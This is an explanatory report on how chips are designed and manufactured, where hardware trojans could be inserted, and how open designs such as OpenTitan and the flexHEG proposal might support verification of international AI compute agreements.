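# Open chip design and open roots of trust as a basis for verifiable AI hardware

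## How is a chip made, and who has to be trusted?

Open chip design means publishing the files that define a computer chip so that people outside the company that designed it can read, check and reuse them. Those files can include the chip's source code, the drawing sent to the factory, and the software that turns the code into the drawing. An open root of trust is a small security circuit with a published design that sits inside a larger device and is used to establish that the device can be trusted. The OpenTitan project publishes one such design.

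Open chip design and open roots of trust have drawn interest from people who work on AI governance. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and several proposals would equip them with a *hardware-enabled mechanism*, a function in or beside the chip that reports its location or use, or holds it to an agreed limit. The mechanism's reports are only as trustworthy as the chip that produces them, and under an agreement between rival states, each side would rely on chips that the other might have designed, built, or kept in its own buildings for years. How much publishing the design would help depends on the process of turning source code into a working device, which is long and involves many parties.

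### From source code to finished chip

A very small circuit is enough to show how a chip is made. The example here is a counter that adds one at every tick of the chip's clock and stops at ten. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licensing schemes in which an AI chip would meter its own clock cycles or data transfers, and would slow down or stop after using up its allowance. Any such meter needs a counter with a limit.

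The designer starts by writing text in a language such as Verilog. For the counter, the key line is `if (count < 10) count <= count + 1;`. At each tick, the circuit adds one to the stored number if it is below ten and otherwise leaves it alone. Engineers call this kind of code register-transfer level, or RTL, because it describes how data move between registers, the small memory cells that hold a value from one tick to the next. A real chip needs far more RTL, and the company that owns the design rarely writes all of it. Firms buy ready-made blocks of RTL from vendors and connect them to their own, according to *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency.

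Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a *netlist*, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Four one-bit cells hold the count. The comparison with ten takes only two gates, an OR and an AND, because a four-digit binary number is ten or more exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the next two digits is 1. The result looks nothing like the line of source code, so engineers run *equivalence checking*, in which software proves that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function. A person could check all sixteen values of the counter by hand, but a processor has far too many possible states for that.

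Placement and routing software then gives every gate a position on the chip and draws the wires between them. The result is the *layout*, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file. This step requires a *process design kit* (PDK) from the foundry, the factory that will make the chip. The PDK describes the devices and rules of one manufacturing process. The software for all these steps is called electronic design automation (EDA). Most companies use commercial EDA tools and a confidential PDK, but in an *open design flow* the source code, tools and PDK are all public. *Basilisk* (Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip taken through an open flow to a layout for manufacture, using the open programs Yosys for synthesis and OpenROAD for placement and routing. The chip can run Linux and contains the equivalent of about 1.1 million gates, compared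 with perhaps two dozen for the counter.

Physical production begins when the foundry, or a separate mask house, turns the layout into masks, the patterned plates used to project each layer onto a silicon wafer. The foundry builds up the transistors and wires. The wafer is then cut into chips, and each chip is sealed in a package with pins and tested. The final step is provisioning, which loads keys and other data that distinguish one chip from another. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, treat provisioning as a separate stage because anyone who learns the secret keys can undermine the chip without changing its circuit.

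The table follows the counter through these steps as an illustration. Most of the kinds of interference it lists come from work by Sisejkovic and colleagues and by Rekhi and colleagues.

| Step | Who acts | What results | How a dishonest actor could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing RTL | Designers; vendors of ready-made blocks | Text files | Add a line that resets the count when a rare value appears on nearby wires, or hide that line in a purchased block |
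| Synthesis | Designers or an outside design house, using EDA tools | Netlist | Disconnect one input of the OR gate, by hand or through a doctored tool, and the counter stops at twelve |
| Placement and routing | Designers or an outside design house, using EDA tools and the PDK | Layout, often a GDSII file | Slip in extra gates, or supply a tainted block as finished geometry |
| Mask making | Foundry or mask house | A set of masks | Edit the layout first, so that every chip carries the change |
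| Fabrication | Foundry | Wafer of bare chips | Alter the chemical doping of a transistor so that a gate sticks, while the drawn shapes stay the same |
| Packaging | Foundry or assembly company | Packaged chip | Add a part, such as an antenna that picks up a secret signal |
| Testing | Manufacturer or test company | Test records; chips cleared for sale | Pass altered chips, or leave open a test port that exposes the counter's internal state |
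| Key loading | Manufacturer or device vendor | Chip with its own keys and identity | Keep a copy of the keys and use it to sign false reports |

### Where interference is cheapest

Engineers call such a deliberate hidden change a *hardware trojan*. It has a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which does the damage. Suppose the counter's trojan resets the count to zero when one particular 64-bit value appears on the wires next to it. A tester trying a billion different values every second would need almost six centuries to try them all. Factory tests look for accidental faults, and they miss too many even of those. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), the number of defective data-centre chips that go undetected is at least ten times the industry's target.

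In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, John Hallman of the toolmaker Siemens EDA says he knows of no publicly documented case of a trojan planted in a commercial chip. He adds that hardware companies say little in public and that researchers have shown the attack to be possible.

Sisejkovic and colleagues try to rank the openings for attack. They score the *effort* of an attack as the difficulty of understanding the design (1 for RTL, 2 for a netlist, 3 for a layout, up to 5 for a finished device), divided by 2 if the attacker works on untrusted premises and by 1 otherwise. *Impact* is the same 1 or 2 for the premises, multiplied by 2 if the attacker has direct access to the design. An outside design house working on RTL is the worst case, with an effort of 0.5 and an impact of 4. A foundry that edits the layout scores 1.5 and 4. These rankings are rough and not based on measurements,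 but Rekhi and colleagues reach a similar order by a different method. On their ten-point scale, a trojan threat from designer, integrator and manufacturer acting together rates 10. The rating drops to 8 if the manufacturer is honest and to 6 if the designer is. They reason that a designer knows which combinations of inputs almost never occur, and so where to hide a trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout.

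This partly favors open design, because publication lets outsiders inspect the stage at which a trojan is easiest to plant. But it also gives the foundry the RTL, so the foundry no longer has to work out what the layout does. By the German study's formula, the foundry's effort would then fall from 1.5 to 0.5, the same as the design house's. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the same tension in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Openness lets everyone stress-test a mechanism, but it also helps a cheat who is looking for ways around it, especially if there was little time to fix the flaws. They suggest that it might be best to publish some details for vetting and keep others secret.

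An attacker can also target the software used to design a chip. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, modelled how compromising this software alone could corrupt a chip, and identified 717 possible attack paths. Using evidence about how roughly ten open tools behave and what outside code they load, they rated 60 paths as highly feasible, 346 as moderately feasible and 311 as poorly supported. They carried out three of the attacks, and most of the 717 remain theoretical. Their findings about outside code suggest that using open tools is not enough to remove the risk. About 90 per cent of the functions built into Yosys came from third-party libraries, and some libraries in these tools had not been updated for more than a decade. Equivalence checking offers some protection because it can expose a netlist that no longer matches its RTL, but the checker is also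 software that an attacker may compromise.

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim "this counter stops at ten", this includes the designers, the tools and their libraries, the PDK, the foundry, and whoever packaged and tested the chip. An outsider who wants to rely on the counter can either trust these parties or check their work. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the available countermeasures from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single check is enough. It recommends several overlapping checks, with the heaviest scrutiny for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm.

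### What a finished chip can prove about itself

Once the chip is in a device, a distant party cannot look at the counter and has to rely on a report. That report depends on the device's *root of trust*, a small hardware block that must work correctly for the device's other security claims to hold. It stores secret keys and performs a few basic cryptographic operations. In *secure boot*, it checks the digital signature on the first software to load when the device starts, and the device refuses to run that software if the signature is wrong. It also provides *attestation*, a signed statement by the device about its identity and the code it has loaded. Anyone can copy a serial number, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests establishing identity with a private key or a physical unclonable function, which is a circuit whose output depends on tiny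 manufacturing variations unique to each chip.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip already in wide use, has keys fused into it at the factory, a secure boot process that checks signed software, and attestation reports (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But a signature shows only that the holder of a key produced a statement and that nobody has altered it since. If a trojan resets the counter to zero just before the root of trust signs it, the signature will still be valid.

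Commercial systems tolerate this because they are designed on the assumption that the manufacturer is honest and that people with physical access to the hardware will not attack it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes both assumptions for trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the rest of the machine. The think tank CNAS (2024) warns that commercial versions of such technologies do not usually defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. In AI governance, that attacker may well be the chip's owner.

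A *tamper-evident* measure lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered with a chip, much as a broken seal does, but it does not prevent the interference. A *tamper-respondent* measure reacts to interference, for instance by deleting the chip's keys when someone opens its housing. A *secure enclosure* is a physical housing that does one or the other. These definitions follow O'Gara and colleagues, who reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the skills and money to defeat. Other writers use that word more loosely, for chips that destroy themselves when someone breaks in. False alarms are a practical problem for tamper-respondent measures, because an alarm that is rare on one chip becomes a regular interruption in a cluster of thousands.

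### Public, correct, and actually in the chip

People discussing open hardware tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. Any one of them can be true even if the others are false.

*The design is public.* Anyone can read the line of Verilog and see how the counter is supposed to work. But perhaps no one competent has read it, and the owner may have published the RTL without the layout.

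Trusting a chip includes trusting that its design is correct. If the designer had typed `count <= 10` instead of `count < 10`, the counter would stop at eleven, even though anyone could read the code. Evidence of correctness comes from tests, from people paid to attack the design, and from formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has a stated property. Proofs about complex designs take a great deal of labour, and a proof of the wrong property is no help.

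Even if the public design file is flawless, the foundry may have made a different chip. To check that a physical chip matches the design, an inspector can grind away a sample chip layer by layer, photograph each layer and compare the photographs with the layout, or can monitor the manufacturing itself.

Baker and colleagues make similar distinctions, saying that designs may need to be disclosed, verified as authentic and tested for vulnerabilities, which would then be repaired. They also warn that a chip might contain a genuine, correct, open root of trust as a decoy, with no real control over the rest of the circuit. A reader of the source code could easily miss this. Verification therefore has to cover the whole chip, or at least every connection through which the root of trust is supposed to exert control.

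The distinction also clarifies what advocates of open hardware promise. Scheffler and colleagues write that an open flow lets third parties reproduce a chip's layout, audit the steps that led to it and verify that its logic matches the RTL. These checks go well beyond what a closed flow allows, but they cover only the steps up to the layout file. Publication is also not always necessary for trust. A government that orders chips from its own trusted designer and foundry may be confident in a design that nobody else has seen, but it cannot pass that confidence on to a rival.

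### Who is checking whom

Work on verification borrows two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the party whose hardware is being examined and who wants to show compliance, and the *verifier* is the party that wants evidence of it. The verifier's task depends heavily on who else it can trust. Sisejkovic and colleagues assume throughout that the owner of the design is honest and worries about suppliers. Baker and colleagues consider a far worse case, in which a government directs the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user to deceive the verifier together. Several of the security experts they interviewed said they do not normally plan for this kind of threat.

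Under domestic regulation, the verifier is a state that can demand records, send inspectors into buildings and punish a chip company that lies, so it may reasonably accept a closed design on the company's word. It may need almost no special hardware. Ansari finds that the tools best suited to this setting include cloud providers' billing records, which already exist, and identity checks on their customers, which are feasible.

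Export control is different because the chips leave the country. The exporting state can usually rely on the designer and perhaps the manufacturer, but the buyer has the hardware and enough time and privacy to tamper with it. The exporter often needs only an accurate report of the chip's location. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns a proposal called flexHEG for monitoring hardware beside AI chips, suggests fitting such functions only to chips bound for particularly untrusted places. Location checks could then expose illegal resale, though they would not stop a determined smuggler. This arrangement requires the exporter to trust the chip and the buyer only to accept it, though a buyer who suspects a hidden off-switch may still want to read the design or may buy elsewhere.

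In a treaty between rivals, each side is both prover and verifier. Each has to believe that the other's chips report truthfully and that the monitoring hardware among its own chips does not leak secrets or execute foreign commands. Neither will take the word of a company under the other's jurisdiction. This is the setting where all three claims have to hold to both sides' satisfaction, and where open design has most to offer. The technology is also least ready for it, since Ansari rates on-chip metering and most of the other mechanisms a treaty would rely on as still needing research and development.

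How strong the evidence must be depends on who might cheat. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and strongly fear discovery. A *covert adversary* will spend a great deal to defeat a mechanism but wants to avoid detection, and so cheats only when detection seems unlikely. In an openly adversarial context, attackers spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A state that has signed a treaty and values its benefits fits the description of a covert adversary well. Chips cannot prevent a state that no longer cares from withdrawing from the treaty.

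A verifier facing a covert adversary does not need unbreakable hardware. Ansari argues on these grounds that tamper-evident assurance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, is the right standard for AI chips. Such inspections can work by sampling. Suppose a state runs 10,000 chips under an agreement and secretly alters 100 of them. An inspector who picks 300 at random, and who can recognise an altered chip, has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the state needs to alter only 10 chips, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. Sampling therefore suits rules about large-scale AI, where a useful violation takes thousands of chips, much better than rules about small systems. It is also less effective if a state expects to gain something decisive before the inspectors report.

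The most important condition is that the inspector can recognise an altered chip. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would edit thousands of chips one at a time, and sees a backdoor inserted at the design, foundry or packaging stage as the more serious danger because it would affect a whole production run. A large sample adds little against such a backdoor, since every chip in the run carries the same change and examining one is enough if the inspector has a way to detect it.

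## Why do AI governance proposals ask for open hardware?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms differ in how much of an AI chip's work they read and in whether they can stop that work. The more a mechanism can read or stop, the more its design has to satisfy the chip's owner as well as the verifier. O'Gara and colleagues discuss four kinds: location checks, cluster checks, workload checks and licences.

A location check requires a chip's owner to reveal little more than the chip's rough position. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without moving the signing key. The verifier therefore has to trust that the key stays in the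 chip. Ansari cites an estimate of under a million dollars for setting up several dozen such servers and running them for several years.

A cluster check determines which chips are working together. If each chip encrypts everything it sends and gives the decryption key only to approved partners, the list of approved partners identifies the chips in the cluster. The verifier then relies on every chip in the cluster to keep its keys secret, and the owner relies on whoever approves the partners.

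Workload checks go much further and might show how much computation went into a model, which data the developer used, or whether the model passed an agreed safety test. To find this out, a device has to read the developer's code, data and model, and release only the conclusion. The verifier has to trust that conclusion, and the owner has to trust that the device releases nothing else.

Licensing also makes it possible to stop a chip from working. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip's performance falls to 1 per cent of normal when its licence expires. An owner in another country could reasonably see this as a foreign off-switch.

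Between rival states, workload checks and licences are therefore the mechanisms that most need a chip both sides trust. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is an attempt to specify such a chip, and Ansari considers it the most comprehensive verification architecture proposed so far.

### The flexHEG design

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which came out in April 2025. David Dalrymple, a co-author of the overview, came up with the original concept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip.

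The *guarantee processor* is a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It reads the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip, along with some of the chip's internal state, checks them against agreed rules and signs the result. Guarantee processors in a cluster can exchange signed receipts and combine them into a statement such as "this model took less than a given amount of computation to train", without revealing the exact figure. An owner might use the processor only to prove such claims, or the parties could set it to block any computation that breaks the rules. Signed updates can change the rules later, which is why the proposal is called flexible.

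The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Sensors detect a break-in, for example through a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when cut. The enclosure then wipes the secret keys and, in the strictest version, destroys the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The detection circuit works independently of the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

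According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the parties only want to verify how chips have been used. A promise about future use requires an enclosure that responds to tampering destructively, because a state could otherwise renounce the promise, remove the guarantee processor and keep computing. Both kinds of enclosure must let heat out without letting a probe in, which is difficult when a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

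How much the guarantee processor can verify depends largely on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne favour an arrangement they call an interlock, which puts the processor on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip. The processor checks the data crossing that boundary and needs little information about the chip's internals. The AI chip can therefore remain a closed product, and flexHEG would not require Nvidia, for example, to publish its accelerator designs.

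For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne suggest building the interlock into the network interface controller, the part that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already replace this controller with another maker's, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks. But in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 AI chips also exchange data over separate, faster links that bypass the controller. To monitor that traffic, the guarantee processor would have to read the chips' memory through a connection that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify. Petrie and Aarne leave the question of how hard it would be to deceive the whole system this way for further research.

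They compare four ways of adding flexHEG functions to AI hardware:

| Version | What changes | Speed and cooperation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | The AI chip or its circuit board includes a guarantee processor | Chip companies must redesign each product; 3.7 to 7.9 years before such chips displace the rest | Deep integration makes outside audits harder, unless the processor is a separate open block |
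| Retrofitted | Someone adds a part to an existing server, or swaps one | Faster, with less help from the chip designer | An attacker can disconnect it more easily, so it depends heavily on the enclosure |
| Firmware | Processors already in the hardware run new low-level code | Fast, but the maker has to sign the code | Auditors cannot easily confirm what a proprietary chip does with the code |
| Software | The server's main processor runs monitoring code in a protected area | Third parties can start now | The owner can run other software instead, and physical attacks may succeed |

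The figure for the integrated version combines the one to four years needed to change the leading designs with the 2.7 to 3.9 years a new generation of chips needs to replace the old one in frontier work. The two fastest versions run on silicon that outsiders cannot inspect. Even if all their code were public, a rival would still have to trust the processor that runs it. Petrie and Aarne accept protected software as a stopgap for use between states while someone develops more trustworthy hardware.

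Dalrymple's original concept was more ambitious. Each device would have been bug-free, tamper-proof, and able to enforce a jointly agreed set of rules by itself. It would not have needed to report to anyone, and no authority would have needed to know who owned it. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not work this way, because nobody could justify trusting a device that much before it had been widely used. Inspectors would still have to examine some devices in person, which would require a register of owners and locations.

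### From mutual distrust to an open design

Petrie and colleagues state their conclusion plainly: for all parties to trust these devices, the devices would have to be fully open source and auditable. The supporting argument runs through all three reports. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A state will limit its own AI development only if it has good evidence that its rivals are doing the same.
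2. Opening its data centres to those rivals would provide evidence, but would also give away military and commercial secrets.
3. A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether each state kept the rules. No institution exists that all the major powers would trust with such access.
4. A device inside the data centre could do the inspector's job, provided that every party trusts the device.
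5. Each party has reason to suspect a device that someone else designed. The owner fears hidden surveillance or remote control, and the verifier fears a deliberate weakness that would let the owner cheat.
6. Neither will accept the manufacturer's word, so each must be able to examine the device for itself.
7. The design therefore has to be open.

Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals include requirements that address the fears in the fifth step. The system must contain no backdoors for surveillance or control and no intentional security flaws, and third parties must be able to verify that it operates as expected. The ban on backdoors mainly protects the owner, and the ban on intentional flaws mainly protects the verifier. Without third-party verification, the owner and the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer to follow both bans.

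The weakest step in the argument is the one from sharing the design to publishing it. Each side must receive the design to examine the device, but two governments could exchange the files in confidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a reason for openness in the oversight of chip production that applies equally well to the design. It argues that the most dangerous attackers are the participating states, which would know the details anyway, so secrecy would mostly shut out independent researchers who might find a flaw and report it. Publication would also help the several manufacturers that would have to build the same block into their products.

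The same report gives four reasons for preferring a non-profit open project to an existing commercial security chip. First, a company's security functions tend to be tied up with its other proprietary systems, so rival manufacturers could not easily copy them. Second, commercial chips are designed to resist weaker attackers than a hostile state. Third, competition pushes companies to release chips before testing them thoroughly. Fourth, buyers are poorly placed to judge the result. Only the first reason has much to do with closed designs as such. A patient, well-funded closed project could avoid the second and third problems, though buyers would still have to take its word that the chip was secure.

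Proposals can realistically ask for open hardware only because the guarantee processor is small. Petrie and Aarne note that it can be simpler than an AI accelerator, that its performance matters less, and that its owner could publish the design without revealing trade secrets.

Even a public design can hide a flaw. *International Security Applications* cites the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two public American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. It proposes that experts from rival states review the design and demand a justification for every choice, since a planted weakness should be hard to justify on engineering grounds. A sufficiently suspicious state might still reject any design it had not helped create, including existing open projects, however carefully developed.

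The case for openness is also weaker for the enclosure than for the processor, because the help that publication gives attackers matters more. Engineers can prove some properties of a logic circuit mathematically, but physical defences are less well understood, and their makers commonly rely on secrecy. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US security standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, and the sellers disclose little about how their defences work. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

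Finally, the parties would have to check what the factory made. *International Security Applications* proposes inspectors at the factory, independent testing of every guarantee processor, and close examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had been altered, examining devices at that rate would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The argument from mutual distrust therefore leads to both an open design and inspection of its manufacture, which together cost much more than publishing files.

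### How much verification would rest on chips

A treaty would not depend on flexHEG alone. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification and argue that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. One layer uses security features built into AI chips. A second uses network taps, which are devices outside the chips that intercept data passing between them, and Baker and colleagues put flexHEG in this layer. A third uses analog sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

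Only one of the six layers needs a trustworthy AI chip, but the two external layers also need electronics that both sides accept. Both sides have to vet and approve the network taps. Analog sensors show how heavily a data centre is being used, and someone then has to rerun parts of the declared work on a separate trusted cluster to check the declaration. Three of the six layers therefore depend on hardware that both sides trust, though much of that hardware could be simpler than AI accelerators and physically separate from them.

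The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people a state has to involve in a violation and how loyal they are. Trusted hardware would therefore be most valuable where a state can keep a violation within a small, loyal group.

Baker and colleagues also call for open hardware. Their list of unsolved research problems includes highly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, protected computing and on-chip tamper-proofing, as well as a method for checking whether a scanned chip layout matches its source code. Makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt the designs.

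Treaty proposals include inspectors more often than on-chip verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or their verification. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include on-chip mechanisms. Some of the eight share authors, so these counts are better evidence of what this small field discusses than of how many experts independently agree.

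Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail before efforts to monitor known ones. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If a dangerous project needs fewer chips than that, guarantee processors in declared data centres will not reveal it. At declared sites, inspectors can have the power cut without relying on trusted chips, but verifying what the chips do allows permitted work to continue.

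Ansari's survey sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four grades by how much development they still need. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no new fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them.

On-chip metering requires R&D, and so do cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG and hardware off-switches, which Ansari considers central to a multilateral treaty. A system in which several governments jointly approve each large training run is speculative. Physical inspections and controls on the supply of chipmaking equipment are further along. Inspections are possible now, and governments already apply some of the controls. These grades are one author's reading of the published literature,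 and classified or company-internal work may be further along.

The survey also compares flexHEG with two other ways of metering an AI chip. The H100 already has performance counters that could be adapted cheaply, but they are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. Another design spreads 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, which together would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is exposed on the chip's surface. FlexHEG puts its defences inside a single enclosure, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure, and a flaw in a standard published design would be present in every device. Ansari would use the existing counters where cloud companies cooperate with their own regulator, and a design like flexHEG for international verification.

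There may be little time to develop and deploy on-chip mechanisms. Ansari relies on a CNAS estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years and deploying them widely would take another four years. Work that began in April 2026, when the survey appeared, would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can impose new features on AI chips partly because so few companies make the chips. That leverage has eroded by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

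### What it would take to build one

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and the hardware installed in them might still be in use when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. They estimated that even if chip companies had started work in April 2025, the integrated version would not have displaced older chips before about the start of 2029. A retrofitted version or a firmware update might take two to four years if it proved easy to fit into modern data centres.

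Little hardware exists so far. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, an external add-on that measures an AI chip's power use in fine detail. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have been working on signed records of how a developer trained a model, using the protected areas of existing processors. These efforts test parts of the idea, but none supplies an open guarantee processor. The flexHEG reports record funding only for the reports themselves, which ARIA commissioned. In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack, which makes large-scale deployment in 2027 very unlikely.

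Petrie and Aarne outline a programme of $10 million to $100 million, a modest sum by the AI industry's standards, run by an organisation outside the chip companies. They estimate that designing an open guarantee processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years and assessing existing network controllers two to four. Adapting tamper-evident enclosures to AI servers would take two to ten, and software to describe and check the computations about 24. Basic compliance checks would take another four, and sophisticated ones ten or more. The total is about 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts into a working system. They roughly estimate that AI developers would tolerate an increase in data-centre costs of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent under regulation and 20 per cent with strong political backing.

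A team could base the open block on an existing design. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips. They also want companies to publish modules they already use, such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the AI chip it manages. Petrie and Aarne name OpenTitan as a possible foundation and also cite Caliptra and TROPIC01, a security chip from Tropic Square. *International Security Applications* lists OpenTitan and Caliptra alongside seL4, an operating-system kernel that could supply software for a guarantee processor but not the circuit. Ansari writes that the flexHEG proposal recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor, but this slightly overstates the flexHEG reports, which present them mainly as designs to build on.

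The difference matters because a guarantee processor has much more to do than a root of trust. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep pace with one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it can recompute samples of the chip's work. It should also store months of logs and read the AI chip's memory. In a network controller, it would also have to encrypt data at 800 gigabits per second or control another circuit that does. An open root of trust could provide the protected keys, secure boot and signatures, but most of the 10 to 40 person-years would presumably go into the rest.

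## How much of OpenTitan can an outsider inspect?

Petrie and Aarne name OpenTitan as a possible foundation for a guarantee processor. It has been in laptops on general sale since March 2026. Anyone can read the source code of its digital circuits and boot software. The analogue circuits, the memory cells and the layout sent to the factory are mostly closed, and they include some of the parts a suspicious government would most want to check.

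The project publishes several designs. Earl Grey, the one in the laptops, is a complete chip that sits beside a device's main processor. Darjeeling is designed to be built into a larger chip. The chipmaker Rivos uses Darjeeling in its server processors, according to *OpenTitan*, a page by lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains the project.

### The Earl Grey chip and how it boots

Earl Grey is a small, slow computer with unusually strong defences. According to OpenTitan's datasheet, it has one megabyte of flash memory, 128 kilobytes of working memory and a 100 MHz processor called Ibex, which uses the open RISC-V instruction set. Two copies of the processor run the same instructions in lockstep, and any mismatch raises an alarm. This protects against *fault injection*, in which an attacker uses a laser pulse or voltage spike to make a chip skip or corrupt an instruction. The processor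 also runs on a deliberately irregular clock and inserts dummy instructions. Both make it harder to work out secret keys by measuring the chip's power use, a kind of *side-channel* attack.

The boot ROM holds 32 kilobytes of code that nobody can change after manufacture. Two kilobytes of memory that can be written only once hold keys and settings. A life-cycle controller tracks whether the chip is in testing, in use or back at the factory for repair, and allows or blocks debugging access accordingly. The key manager derives the chip's keys. Separate engines encrypt data with AES, compute hashes (short fingerprints of data) and do the large-number arithmetic behind RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. An alert handler collects alarms from the whole chip and responds to them.

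When the chip starts, control passes from the boot code in ROM to a second program called ROM_EXT, and then to the owner's firmware. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain, and OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* covers the analogue block that supports it.

1. The analogue block detects power, starts the clocks and releases the chip from reset. The ROM controller hashes the boot code to check that it is intact.
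2. The boot code copies settings from one-time memory into the analogue block. It then checks whether that block's sensors have raised an alarm.
3. The boot code verifies the signature on ROM_EXT with public keys in one-time memory. These keys belong to the "silicon creator", the company responsible for the chip.
4. ROM_EXT verifies the signature on the owner's firmware. It blocks the firmware's access to the most sensitive parts of the chip and then hands over control.

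During boot, each program hashes the next one before running it. The key manager combines that hash with a secret unique to the chip to derive a new secret, roughly as *new secret = f(old secret, hash of next program)*. If someone changes even one byte of a program, the chip derives different keys from that point on. It can then no longer sign reports with the key that a remote verifier expects, even if the altered program passed the signature check.

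The boot software also defends against fault injection. ROM_EXT repeats important checks immediately after they succeed, and it represents "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These numbers differ in eight bits, so flipping one bit does not turn "false" into "true".

### From launch to Chromebooks

Google started shipping devices with purchased security chips in 2009. The vendors gave Google little or no access to their source code, and by 2014 it had concluded that it needed its own design, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Google began OpenTitan with lowRISC and other partners in 2018, and they announced the project in November 2019.

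OpenTitan's timeline dates the RTL freeze, after which engineers stop changing the source code, to June 2023, and the first tape-out, when the layout goes to the factory, to November. *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project*, a press release republished by Design & Reuse, dates the tape-out to June. The partners had working chips by February 2024, and Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, started production a year later. Google expected Chromebooks with the chip before the end of 2025 but announced them on 4 March 2026, in *OpenTitan shipping in production*.

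The same announcement said that Google was preparing the chip for its data centres and expected to deploy it there later in 2026. It is unclear whether that has happened. lowRISC's *Newsroom* listed no data-centre launch as of late November, though lowRISC does say that "several Google products and services" use the chips. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, which tested the chips, refers in its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* to chips already "integrated into servers and Chromebooks", but elsewhere on the same page says they will "soon" be in Google data centres. Deployment may have begun without an announcement. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) also lists OpenTitan among the projects behind its data-centre security chips, but it predates the production chip, so it doesn't show whether that chip has been deployed.

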